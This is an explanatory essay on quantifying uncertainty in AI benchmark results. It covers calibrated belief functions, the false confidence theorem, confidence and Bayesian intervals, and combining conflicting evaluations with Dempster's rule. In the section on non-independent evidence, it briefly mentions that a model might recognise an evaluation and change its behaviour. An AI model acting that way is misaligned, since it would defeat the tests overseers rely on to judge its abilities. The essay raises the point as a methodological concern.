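A method that reports high belief should seldom be wrong when it does so. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, state this requirement, which they take from Martin and Liu, as follows. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1,

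the probability that Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α is at most α,

where the probability is over repeated samples. If a method meets this condition, a false claim receives a belief of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of evaluations. This property is validity. It is easy to achieve by never believing anything, since a method that always reports [0, 1] is valid, so it can only be a minimum standard.

Relative likelihood passes this test for claims that one success rate is above or below a threshold. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on binomial probabilities, if a given rate is the true one, the probability of a count at least as far above (or below) expectation as the observed count is at most that rate's relative likelihood. The method is too cautious here, which is why its belief is so low. But with several unknown rates it can fail badly. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories, the model's earlier success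 rate in each is known, and none has changed. With many tasks per category, the false claim "at least one rate has changed" would get a belief of 0.95 or more about 82% of the time. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) likewise notes that raw relative likelihood seems to offer no control over such errors.

Dempster's method also passes for threshold claims, because its belief in "at least 60%" is 1 minus an ordinary one-sided p-value. It fails for some other claims. Suppose the true rate is exactly 60%, so the claim "the rate is outside 59.9% to 60.1%" is false. The random interval is unlikely to overlap such a narrow band, so the method gives this claim a belief above 0.91 for every possible count from 0 to 200. A valid method could give a false claim that much belief in at most 9% of samples.

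The calibrated contour passes this test for every claim A. Let θ be the true rate. If A is false, θ belongs to the denial of A, so the denial has plausibility at least π(θ) and A has belief at most 1 − π(θ). Belief in A can therefore reach 1 − α only if π(θ) is at most α. Since π(θ) is a p-value for the true rate, this happens in at most a fraction α of samples.

The proof covers all false claims simultaneously, so the guarantee still holds if an evaluator chooses a threshold after seeing the results. It would not hold for an ordinary significance test chosen that way.

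### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues arrived at validity while studying a problem with predicting satellite collisions. Operators estimate the paths of two objects from noisy tracking data and calculate the probability that they will collide. As the data get worse, the calculated probability eventually falls, because the distribution spreads out and leaves little probability in the small region where the objects would collide. If the uncertainty in the distance is ten times the combined size of the objects, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, even when they are on course to collide.

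They prove that this can happen with any ordinary probability distribution for a fixed unknown quantity, provided the distribution is continuous and its density is bounded. For any belief level below 1, any frequency below 1, and any true value, some false claim gets at least that much belief at least that often. The proof takes a neighbourhood of the true value so small that the distribution almost never gives it more than a small probability. The claim that the true value lies outside this neighbourhood is false, but it gets all the remaining probability.

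The benchmark has the same problem. With a uniform prior on the success rate, the Bayesian probability that the rate is outside 59.9% to 60.1% is at least 97.6% for every possible count of successes, even if the true rate is 60%. Running more tasks would help with this band, but a narrower band would still have the problem.

The cause is additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1. Any probability that the data can't justify putting on the narrow band therefore goes to its denial. A belief function can leave that mass uncommitted, but it doesn't always leave enough. Balch and colleagues warn that a slightly non-additive method can have the problem almost as badly. Dempster's interval, which has a gap of 0.049 between its bounds, is an example.

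### Replies to the theorem

One could object that nobody asks whether a success rate is outside 59.9% to 60.1%. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024), Martin accepts that it is in a sense obvious that affected claims exist, and that statisticians have largely ignored the false confidence theorem partly for this reason. He adds that roughly linear claims, including thresholds on a single rate, are known to be safe. For the claim that the success rate is at least 60%, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.712, which lies within Dempster's bounds and is not a concern.

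But false confidence can affect claims that evaluators do care about. Martin proves that, in a standard model with normally distributed errors, it affects claims that the truth lies outside a convex region when the truth is actually on the region's curved edge. In one of his examples, the claim is that the combined distance of two unknown averages from zero exceeds a certain value. The claim is false, but its Bayesian probability never drops below 0.6.

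The same geometric problem affects the spread of success rates across categories. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories of 20 tasks, the true success rate is 62% in all ten, and the evaluator puts a separate uniform prior on each category's rate. In nearly every sample, the posterior probability that the rates have a standard deviation above 3 percentage points would be more than 99.9%. This error could easily lead an evaluator to report that a model's abilities are "uneven".

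A Bayesian would answer that separate uniform priors are a poor choice, since they treat ten equal rates as practically impossible. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains the theorem this way, attributing false confidence to the wrong prior. If the true rates come from the prior, Bayesian beliefs are right on average. A prior that lets the categories share information would help in the example above. But the same paper concludes that when the truth is one fixed value, no prior that spreads probability over several values can guarantee validity. The Bayesian answer therefore works best for an evaluator with good evidence about the distribution of success rates, such as results from many similar models.

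Another reply, *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023), points out that the theorem doesn't apply to distributions that put positive probability on a single value, and argues that such distributions solve the satellite problem. It also presents a "null belief theorem" as an argument against valid non-additive methods. A drawback of these methods is that they can avoid strong belief in a false claim by giving little belief to its true denial as well. For example, if the true rate is 60%, the calibrated contour gives the true claim "the rate is between 59.9% and 60.1%" a belief of 0 for every count near 120.

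Denœux objects to calibration itself, because a p-value depends on results that didn't happen, and therefore on the evaluator's plans. Suppose the evaluator had intended to stop at the 76th fail, which came on task 200. The likelihood would be the same as before. But at a 60% pass rate, the chance of doing at least this well would be 0.28 instead of 0.31, so the calibrated belief could change even though every task had the same result. Martin and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, judging how reliable a conclusion is requires considering what else the evaluation could have shown. The dispute has little practical effect for a benchmark with a fixed task list, but an evaluator who stops early should state the stopping rule.

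The case for validity is therefore weakest for a single threshold fixed in advance, where Dempster's method and a uniform prior both behave well. It is much stronger when a report makes many claims or compares many categories.

### Choosing among valid methods

Any family of nested confidence sets produces a valid contour, so many methods are valid, and they can give different answers. An evaluator who cares only about minimum performance could use one-sided sets, which run from a lower limit up to 100%. For 124 passes, "at least 60%" would then get [0.692, 1], with the same belief as Dempster's method and a guarantee for every claim. However, claims of the form "at most 80%" would always have zero belief.

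In June 2026, Max Raner proposed a way to compare such methods in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*. The evaluator first chooses a penalty, such as the distance from the true rate or the width of the confidence set. The comparison then has three steps:

1. For each level α, take the set of rates with plausibility of at least α and find the worst penalty within it.
2. Average these penalties over all levels from 0 to 1.
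3. Average the result over repeated samples.

Raner calls the final number the Choquet risk, and lower is better. If the penalty is the width of the set, the second step gives the area under the contour. For 124 passes, this area is about 0.06 for the two-sided contour and 0.38 for the one-sided contour, which keeps every rate up to 100% plausible. The two-sided contour is far better by this measure, although it gives less belief to "at least 60%".

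The ranking depends on the penalty. Raner notes that a contour can be efficient for errors in one quantity and inefficient for errors in a transformation of it, such as the odds of a pass instead of the pass rate. The evaluator therefore has to make an explicit choice. If a report has to support one minimum threshold, the one-sided contour is the sensible option, and the evaluator should commit to it before seeing the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever direction favours the claim, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

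Requiring validity doesn't have to waste information. Raner cites a result by Martin and Jonathan Williams that the two-sided contour becomes as precise as the best standard methods as samples grow. In the 124-pass example, calibration already gives a more precise answer, since the contour covers an area of 0.06, compared with 0.09 for relative likelihood.

### Adding the unresolved items

Before the hand review, the evaluator knew only that the full count was between 118 and 138 passes. The safest way to include sampling noise is to take the lower confidence limit for 118 passes and the upper confidence limit for 138. With exact 95% binomial limits, this gives a range of 51.8% to 75.3% for the success rate.

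This combined interval contains the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, whatever made the 20 items go missing. Both limits of the interval for a given count rise with the count, so the interval for any count from 118 to 138 lies within the combined one. For example, the interval for a count of 124 runs from 54.9% to 68.8%. The combined interval therefore contains the true success rate whenever the interval for the unknown true count does.

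| Known about the count | What the interval covers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 118 to 138 passes | Benchmark score | 59% to 69% |
| 124 passes, after review | Success rate | 54.9% to 68.8% |
| 118 to 138 passes | Success rate | 51.8% to 75.3% |

The guarantee covers the success rate for tasks like those in the full list of 200, including the 20 unresolved ones. If the evaluator dropped those 20 and treated the other 180 as the sample, the interval would describe a population without the kinds of tasks that crash or provoke disputes.

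The combined interval usually covers the true rate more often than its nominal 95%. Its lower end counts all 20 missing items as fails and its upper end counts them all as passes, which can't both be right. It also allows a 2.5% error at each end, although the ends are so far apart that the true rate can be close to only one of them. If each item goes missing independently of how the others turned out, allowing 5% at each end gives roughly 95% coverage and narrows the interval to 52.9%–74.4%. Without that assumption, the wider interval is safer.

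Belief functions combine with worst-case bounds in the same way. The evaluator calculates the belief interval for every count from 118 to 138 and reports the lowest belief and the highest plausibility. The result is still valid because the reported belief is never higher than the belief from the true count. With the two-sided contour, "at least 60%" gets [0, 1] before the review, since 118 passes is 59%, and "at least 55%" gets [0.74, 1]. The review raises the belief in "at least 60%" from 0 to 0.435 with no new task runs.

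### Why grading masses can't stand in for sampling noise

The hand-chosen masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on neighbourhoods of 124 passes gave "the score is at least 60%" the interval [0.5, 1]. Those masses describe how far re-grading might move the count on these 200 tasks, and they don't depend on how many tasks the benchmark has. The interval is therefore not a statement about the success rate, even though it looks similar to the calibrated [0.435, 1].

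On a smaller benchmark, the same masses can give a false claim a belief of 1. Suppose there are 50 tasks, the distances are still 1, 3 and 6 percentage points, and the true success rate is just under 60%. With 33 or more passes, even the widest neighbourhood stays at or above 60%, so the evaluator becomes certain of the false claim "at least 60%". This would happen in about 24% of samples, whereas a valid method would never be certain of a false claim. The masses could still be reasonable for doubt about the grades, but it is a mistake to use them for sampling noise, which they don't address.

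To cover both kinds of doubt, the evaluator needs a limit on grading errors that comes from data. If re-grading changed the count by at most 6 in 95% of audits of comparable benchmarks, the true count is probably between 118 and 130. Taking the lower confidence limit for 118 and the upper one for 130 gives a success rate between 51.8% and 71.6%. Each of the two steps can fail 5% of the time, so the interval contains the true success rate at least 90% of the time. Balch and colleagues add error rates in the same way for a pair of satellites, and the method works whether or not the errors are independent.

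### Linked tasks and repeated runs

All the figures so far assume that the tasks are independent. That assumption fails for linked tasks, like the physics problems that GLM 5.3 got wrong together. Suppose the 200 tasks form 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.1 percentage points. The calibrated belief in "at least 60%" falls from 0.435 to about 0.30. If an evaluator ignores the groups and reports 0.435, the method's guarantee no longer applies.

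Repeated runs cause a larger error if the evaluator counts each one as a new task. In the earlier case of six runs on each of the 200 tasks, treating the 1,200 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.9. If the average score is 62%, the belief in "at least 60%" is then about 0.84 instead of 0.51.

In both cases, the evaluator should treat each unit they sampled as one observation. With repeated runs, the unit is the task, so they should average the runs on each task. With linked tasks, the unit is the whole group, and they should estimate the noise from the differences between groups. Forty groups are enough for a rough estimate. With only four or five, the estimate of the sampling error is so uncertain that the evaluator would do better to report the benchmark score and make no claim about new tasks.

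## Choosing between belief functions and simpler intervals

Most published proposals for reporting uncertainty in AI evaluations use a confidence interval or a Bayesian model, not a belief function. Both are easier to explain and don't require the evaluator to assign masses. A belief function is therefore worth the effort only if it represents something the simpler methods leave out.

### Confidence intervals

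*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a larger population and recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For 124 passes in 200 tasks, the observed success rate is 62% and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 62%, from 55.3% to 68.7%.

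Miller, who works at Anthropic, also adjusts the standard error for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and accounting for the groups raised it to 1.34.

When two models are tested on the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their results task by task. Suppose a model C passes 112 of the 200 tasks in the invented example, 12 fewer than the original model. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of 6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 15.6. But if the two models' results differ on only 28 tasks, and the original model passes 20 of those, the paired interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1. Even with pairing, detecting a small difference requires a large benchmark. In one of Miller's examples, it takes about 969 questions to detect a 3-point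 difference 80% of the time.

Many benchmarks are much smaller than that, and the standard formula assumes enough questions for the average to follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and known success rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Miller's adjustment for groups also gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks.

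The formula is least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, it gives an interval of 94.1% to 101.9%, and for a perfect score the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval from a uniform prior. The Wilson interval for 49 out of 50 is 89.5% to 99.6%. For 124 out of 200 it is 55.1% to 68.4%, so the choice of interval makes little difference at that score.

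The main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior. With other distributions, its coverage was generally no worse than the standard formula's. This result is good evidence for using the Bayesian method, although coverage averaged over many possible rates is a weaker guarantee than validity.

Leaderboards need a further correction because readers use them to compare many pairs of models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if it had been the only comparison. The models date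 from 2024, and Chandrahas had only their total scores, so could not run paired tests, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

None of this accounts for errors in the answer key. The 0.8-point gap is about 112 questions. It would disappear if, on 56 questions (0.4% of the test), the key wrongly credited the leader and the other model had the right answer.

### Missing results that the evaluator chose at random

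*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who plans five runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can afford only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The method randomly picks one run for every task, then a second run for 220 randomly chosen tasks. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the unobserved runs are probably similar to the observed ones, which justifies a narrower interval.

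On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals than picking all 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. For agents with up to two attempts per run, its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. The intervals describe the average over the planned runs, not the success rate on new tasks.

The LiveCodeBench test is missing three-quarters of its planned results, so worst-case bounds would be 75 points wide. Yet for at least half of the configurations, the confidence intervals had an average width of 4 points or less. They can be narrower because the evaluator chose at random which runs to skip. Crashes and disputes aren't random in this way, so in those cases the evidence may support only the wide range.

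### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that methods like Miller's need more data than many agent evaluations can provide. Their software, from the UK AI Security Institute, fits a hierarchical model, in which the success rates of related groups of tasks come from a shared distribution. Each group's estimate therefore draws on the other groups' results, especially when the group has few tasks. The evaluator gets a credible interval for each group and for overall performance. Given the model and its prior, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

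In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeds on 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is about 78%, while HiBayES estimates overall performance at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. They call the plain average an overestimate, but it is higher because it gives every item equal weight, whereas the HiBayES estimate gives every domain equal weight. Neither figure is right until the claim specifies a mix of tasks.

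One of their decision rules treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which can mislead when a model is tested on few tasks. A model that passes 6 of 10 tasks has a 95% interval of about 31% to 83%, which contains the whole interval for a model that passes 124 of 200. The rule would treat these two models as equivalent, but ten tasks are too few to show that they perform equally well.

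The evidence for hierarchical models is otherwise encouraging. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from repeatedly resampling whole groups of tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, found that well-specified hierarchical models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but rely on more assumptions about the data. Very small samples remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

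### Sets of priors in HIP-LLM

HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025, has a hierarchy like that of HiBayES but replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each subdomain, such as basic Python tasks, has its own success rate. The rates within a domain come from a shared Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ and a strength ν, and a larger ν pulls the rates closer together.
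2. The evaluator doesn't know μ or ν, so each has its own prior. Four settings control these priors, and the evaluator gives a range for each setting instead of a single value.
3. The software calculates a posterior distribution for many combinations of settings. At each possible success rate, it records the lowest and highest cumulative probability. The band between these two curves is the posterior envelope.
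4. Usage weights combine the subdomains into domains, and the domains into an overall rate. Each weight is the share of that kind of task in the expected use of the model.

The ranges need to be chosen carefully because they can include priors the assessor didn't intend. In one example, an assessor expects a reliability of 80% to 90% and lets the first setting, a, run from 8 to 18 and the second, b, from 2 to 4. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so these ranges also allow a mean of 8/12, or 67%. The envelope can also be slightly too narrow, because the experiments used 160 sampled combinations per domain and might have missed the most extreme one.

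Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, all of which newer models have overtaken. They used two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. Sonnet 4.5 got 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so raising the weight on RACE-H from 10% to 90% lowers its combined reading score only from 89% to 85%. GPT-4o got 91% and 55%, so the same change lowers its score from 87% to 59%. The paper's text is inconsistent with its accuracy table on GPT-4o's RACE-H performance, so this example is more useful for illustrating usage weights than for judging the model.

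They also ran a simulation in which the true overall rate was 58.6%, with 1,900 tasks in four subdomains.

| Method | Usage weights | 90% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBayES | Correct | 54.6% to 60.1% | 5.5 |
| HIP-LLM | Correct | 54.5% to 61.0% | 6.5 |
| HIP-LLM | In proportion to dataset size | 55.3% to 59.4% | 4.1 |

All three intervals contain the true rate. The set of priors added only about a point to the width, while the wrong usage weights made the result look much more precise. Weighting by dataset size gives the most weight to the subdomains with the most data, so it reduces sampling error even when users have a different mix of tasks.

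HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that results are independent once the success rates are fixed. The paper warns against applying it to agent workflows in which tasks share memory. Its stress test represents shared memory by raising the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% or 94.5%. This moves the envelope but doesn't show how much wider it should be. HIP-LLM also takes every grade as given, so it can't represent an unresolved item.

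### The running example under each method

For the invented benchmark, a simple set of priors is every Beta(α, β) distribution with α and β between 1 and 3. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use these ranges to illustrate the idea with coin flips. After 124 passes and 76 fails, each prior becomes a Beta(124 + α, 76 + β) distribution with mean

(124 + α) / (200 + α + β).

The mean lies between 125/204 and 127/204, or 61.3% and 62.3%. The probability that the success rate is at least 60% lies between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the prior. The table gives the ranges before and after the hand review, using 95% intervals for the success rate.

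| Method | Quantity | Before the review, with 20 unresolved items | After the review, with 124 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case range | Benchmark score | 59% to 69% | 62% |
| Wilson interval, unresolved items count as fails | Success rate | 52.1% to 65.6% | 55.1% to 68.4% |
| Wilson interval, unresolved items dropped | Success rate | 58.4% to 72.1% | 55.1% to 68.4% |
| Set of Beta priors, every possible count | Success rate | 51.5% to 75.3% | 54.5% to 68.8% |
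| Exact confidence interval, every possible count | Success rate | 51.8% to 75.3% | 54.9% to 68.8% |

With 200 tasks, doubt about the prior widens the interval by about 1 point, while the unresolved items widen it by about 10. An evaluator with limited time should therefore work on the unresolved items first. With only 10 tasks, the prior would matter much more.

### Which defects each method represents

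| Defect | Confidence interval | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Set of priors | Worst-case range | Belief function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks, or variation between runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a sampling model |
| Linked tasks | With clustered errors | With a level for the groups | With a level for the groups | No | If the sampling model includes the groups |
| Missing or disputed results | Only by assuming a pass rate | Only with a prior for their pass rate | With a wide enough set of priors for their pass rate | Yes | Yes |
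| Partly reliable evidence about those results | No | With a complete prior | With a set of priors | No | Yes |
| Doubt about the prior | No prior needed | No | Yes | No prior needed | No prior needed in the methods above |
| Weak elicitation, or a benchmark that is too easy | No | No | No | Lower bound only | Lower bound, and an upper one if separate evidence supports it |

### What belief functions add

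A Bayesian model can include the 20 unresolved items, but it needs a prior for them. Suppose the evaluator treats every number of passes from 0 to 20 as equally likely. The claim "the score is at least 60%" is true if at least 2 of these items pass, so its probability is 19/21, or about 90%. This apparently strong support comes entirely from the prior. The belief interval of [0, 1] correctly shows that the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

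Belief functions are most useful when evidence about the unresolved items is informative but not fully reliable, like the log-reading script's report in the opening example. Because the script's output might be unrelated to the logs, the worst-case range stays at 59% to 69% after the report. With a belief function, the report raises the belief in "at least 60%" from 0 to 0.8, and the same masses give an interval for any other set of the score bands without new assumptions.

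### When a range says the same more simply

Without evidence like the script's report, two ranges are usually more informative than a belief interval. Readers can easily understand "The score is between 59% and 69%, and the success rate is between 51.8% and 75.3%" and apply their own threshold. The belief interval for "at least 60%" would be [0, 1], which omits the score's lower bound of 59%.

Belief functions also don't always separate ignorance from randomness. After the review has settled every grade, the calibrated contour still gives "the success rate is at least 60%" the interval [0.435, 1], whose width comes entirely from sampling noise. A reader who sees only this interval can't tell whether the evaluator should run more tasks or check more grades, so the evaluator still has to report the range of scores separately.

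Different frameworks sometimes give the same numbers. For 124 passes, the set of priors Beta(t, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1, gives a probability of 0.692 to 0.741 that the success rate is at least 60%. Dempster's random interval gives exactly the same bounds. An evaluator who only needs threshold claims can use whichever description the audience knows better.

Some judgements can't be expressed as a belief function. Suppose each attempt gets a pass, a fail or partial credit, and an expert says only that a pass is at least as likely as a fail. This limits the probability of a fail to at most 0.5. The belief function with the same bounds on every claim puts 0.5 on {pass, partial credit} and 0.5 on all three results. But it allows a 40% chance of a fail, a 60% chance of partial credit and no chance of a pass, which contradicts the expert's judgement. A general set of probabilities can include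 the condition P(pass) ≥ P(fail) directly. The problem doesn't arise with only two results, because the judgement then means that a pass has a probability of at least 0.5.

### Choosing by the kind of defect

The evaluator should start from the defects in the evidence and use the simplest method that represents them:

- If every result is settled, use a Wilson or Bayesian interval, with paired differences for comparing models and an adjustment for linked tasks.
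- If the tasks fall into many small, related groups, use a hierarchical model and state the weight of each group. Switch to a set of priors if reasonable priors lead to different conclusions.
- If some results are unresolved and there is no reliable evidence about them, report the worst-case range for the score and a confidence interval that covers every possible count.
- If there is partly reliable evidence about the unresolved results, and the evaluator can justify the masses, use a belief function.
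- If the evidence includes judgements about which of several results is likelier, use a general set of probabilities.

In the invented example, the two ranges are enough until the script reports its 6 passes. A belief function is then worth using until hand review resolves the 20 items. After that, a Wilson interval is enough for the success rate.

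## Combining results from several evaluations

Evaluators often have more than one test of the same capability, and the results can conflict. Dempster-Shafer theory has its own method for merging the results, called Dempster's rule of combination, which is probably the theory's best-known tool and certainly its most disputed.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw without help. The frame is {capable, not capable}. In test one, the model found the flaws, but the evaluator estimates a 0.4 chance that the solutions had leaked into its training data, which would make the result uninformative. The evaluator therefore assigns 0.6 to {capable} and 0.4 to the whole frame. In test two, the model failed, but there is a 0.5 chance that broken tools caused the failure, so the evaluator assigns 0.5 to {not capable} and 0.5 to the whole frame.

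The rule has four steps:

1. Pair each focal set from one test with each focal set from the other, and find the answers they share.
2. Multiply the two masses and give the product to the shared answers.
3. Add up the products of the pairs that share no answer. This total is the conflict, K. Discard it.
4. Divide the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

Özgün and Pinto Prieto, in *A Qualitative Logic for Uncertain Evidence and Belief Comparison*, give the equivalent formula. For any non-empty set A,

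m(A) = (the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A) / (1 − K).

| | Test two: {not capable}, 0.5 | Test two: whole frame, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test one: {capable}, 0.6 | No shared answer, 0.30 | {capable}, 0.30 |
| Test one: whole frame, 0.4 | {not capable}, 0.20 | Whole frame, 0.20 |

The conflict is 0.30. Dividing the other three products by 0.70 gives 0.43 for "capable", 0.29 for "not capable" and 0.29 undecided, after rounding. The belief interval for "capable" is [0.43, 0.71].

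Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, identifies two assumptions behind this arithmetic. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and discarding the conflict assumes that they can't really contradict each other. Here, the two tests can't both be sound, because the model can't be both capable and not capable. Ruling out that case lowers the probability that test one is sound from 0.6 to 0.43, and that test two is sound from 0.5 to 0.29.

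The second assumption fails if the tests measure different things. If the model had much better tools in test one, it could be capable with those tools and incapable without them. Both results would then be correct, and the evaluator should report them as two claims instead of combining them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining test one with itself raises the belief in "capable" from 0.6 to 0.84, and a third copy raises it to 0.94, even though the copies add no new evidence. Dempster's rule treats the copies as independent, each with its own 0.4 chance of being worthless, so the rule calculates the chance that two copies are both worthless as only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

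Partial overlap between benchmarks is easy to miss. Suppose a second benchmark also assigns 0.6 to "capable", and there is a 0.3 chance that a single leak exposed the solutions to both. Each benchmark also has a separate 1-in-7 chance of some other fault. Each is still sound with probability 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6, but the chance that both are worthless is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)², or 0.31. The belief in "capable" should therefore be 0.69, not the 0.84 obtained by treating the benchmarks as independent. An evaluator who knows nothing about the overlap can justify a belief of only 0.6, because the two benchmarks might be sound in exactly the same cases.

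Benchmarks can share tasks, answer keys, graders, software or leaks. Language-model graders are an especially likely source of overlap because different models often make the same mistakes.

The evidence in AI safety arguments may not be independent either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One is that two of the argument's claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method rather than independent evaluations. Another is that the model might recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. That could spoil several tests at once, even if they shared no tasks or graders.

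### Zadeh's example

*Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* retells the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the 0.0001 to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

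The exact masses don't matter. If each doctor put 0.6 on their own first diagnosis and 0.4 on a tumour, the tumour would still be certain after combination. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this feature as hard to accept.

In an AI evaluation, the error could be harder to spot. Suppose one test assigns 0.99 to "low" and 0.01 to "middle", and another assigns 0.99 to "high" and 0.01 to "middle". The rule then assigns 1 to "middle". A reader could easily mistake this for a sensible compromise, even though each test assigned only 0.01 to "middle".

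Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor gives concussion a plausibility of 0 and the second does the same to meningitis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis neither has ruled out. *DSmT*, which favours a different rule, objects that one such defence, by Rolf Haenni, solves a modified example and leaves the original open. That is true, but the modification is reasonable, since doctors can be wrong. If each doctor's report has just a 1% chance of being worthless, the same rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and about 0.015 to a tumour. The defence is therefore good for evaluators who never treat a test as infallible, but it doesn't help readers who see only the combined result.

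### What to do about conflict

The table applies several responses to the two tests of finding software flaws.

| Method | Interval for "capable" | What happens to the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Test one alone | [0.60, 1] | None arises |
| Test two alone | [0, 0.50] | None arises |
| Dempster's rule | [0.43, 0.71] | Discards 0.30 and rescales |
| Yager's rule | [0.30, 0.80] | Moves 0.30 to the whole frame |
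| Dempster's rule, with test two discounted by half | [0.53, 0.88] | Discards 0.15 and rescales |
| Average | [0.30, 0.75] | Does not calculate it |

Philippe Smets proposed leaving the conflict on the empty set instead of rescaling. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* reports that, in a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, this leaves 0.99 on the empty set and 0.01 on the shared answer. Smets allowed for the true answer being missing from the frame, but "capable" and "not capable" cover every possibility, so conflict between the two software tests points to a faulty test or an ambiguous claim. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict as ignorance, which widens the interval.

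Publishing the conflict, K, with the original masses is better than rejecting any combination whose K exceeds a set limit. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* questions why a conflict of 0.6999 should be acceptable and 0.7001 not. K also isn't a pure measure of disagreement, since two identical reports that each put 0.5 on "capable" and 0.5 on "not capable" have a conflict of 0.5.

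To discount a doubtful test, the evaluator multiplies each of its masses by the test's estimated reliability and moves the rest to the whole frame. A reliability of 0.5 reduces test two's mass on "not capable" from 0.5 to 0.25, and the combined belief in "capable" rises from 0.43 to 0.53. The reliability estimate must come from evidence about the test, such as an audit of its tools, because discounting a test for an unwelcome result would let the evaluator choose the answer. Test two's 0.5 on the whole frame already accounts for its tool problems, so discounting the test for those problems would count them twice.

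**Averaging.** Averaging the two tests gives 0.30 to "capable", 0.25 to "not capable" and 0.45 to the whole frame. This is like picking one test at random and relying on it. Averaging test one with itself leaves the belief at 0.6, so counting a test twice adds no confidence. But two independent tests that each give 0.6 also average to 0.6, even though together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Duplicates can still distort the average when tests disagree. For example, averaging ten copies of test one with one of test two raises the belief in "capable" from 0.30 to 0.55.

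It is best not to combine the results when the tests measure different quantities or when nobody can say how their faults are related. If the two intervals are reported separately, the reader can see that one test supports the claim and the other opposes it, which the combined interval of [0.43, 0.71] doesn't show.

### Evidence or bounds on a probability

*Two views of belief* (Halpern and Fagin, 1992) argues that many apparent paradoxes come from mixing two interpretations of a belief function: as a generalised probability, whose values are bounds, and as a representation of evidence. Updating on new information makes sense when the values are bounds, but combining belief functions with Dempster's rule makes sense only when they represent evidence.

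If the results of the two software tests are read as bounds, test one requires the probability of "capable" to be at least 0.6 and test two requires it to be at most 0.5. No probability satisfies both, so at least one bound is wrong and they can't be combined. If the results are instead read as evidence from two fallible tests, the masses can be combined, and the resulting belief of 0.43 in "capable" is meaningful. Pearl also finds no natural explanation of how the sets of probabilities corresponding to two belief functions would produce the set corresponding to their combination.

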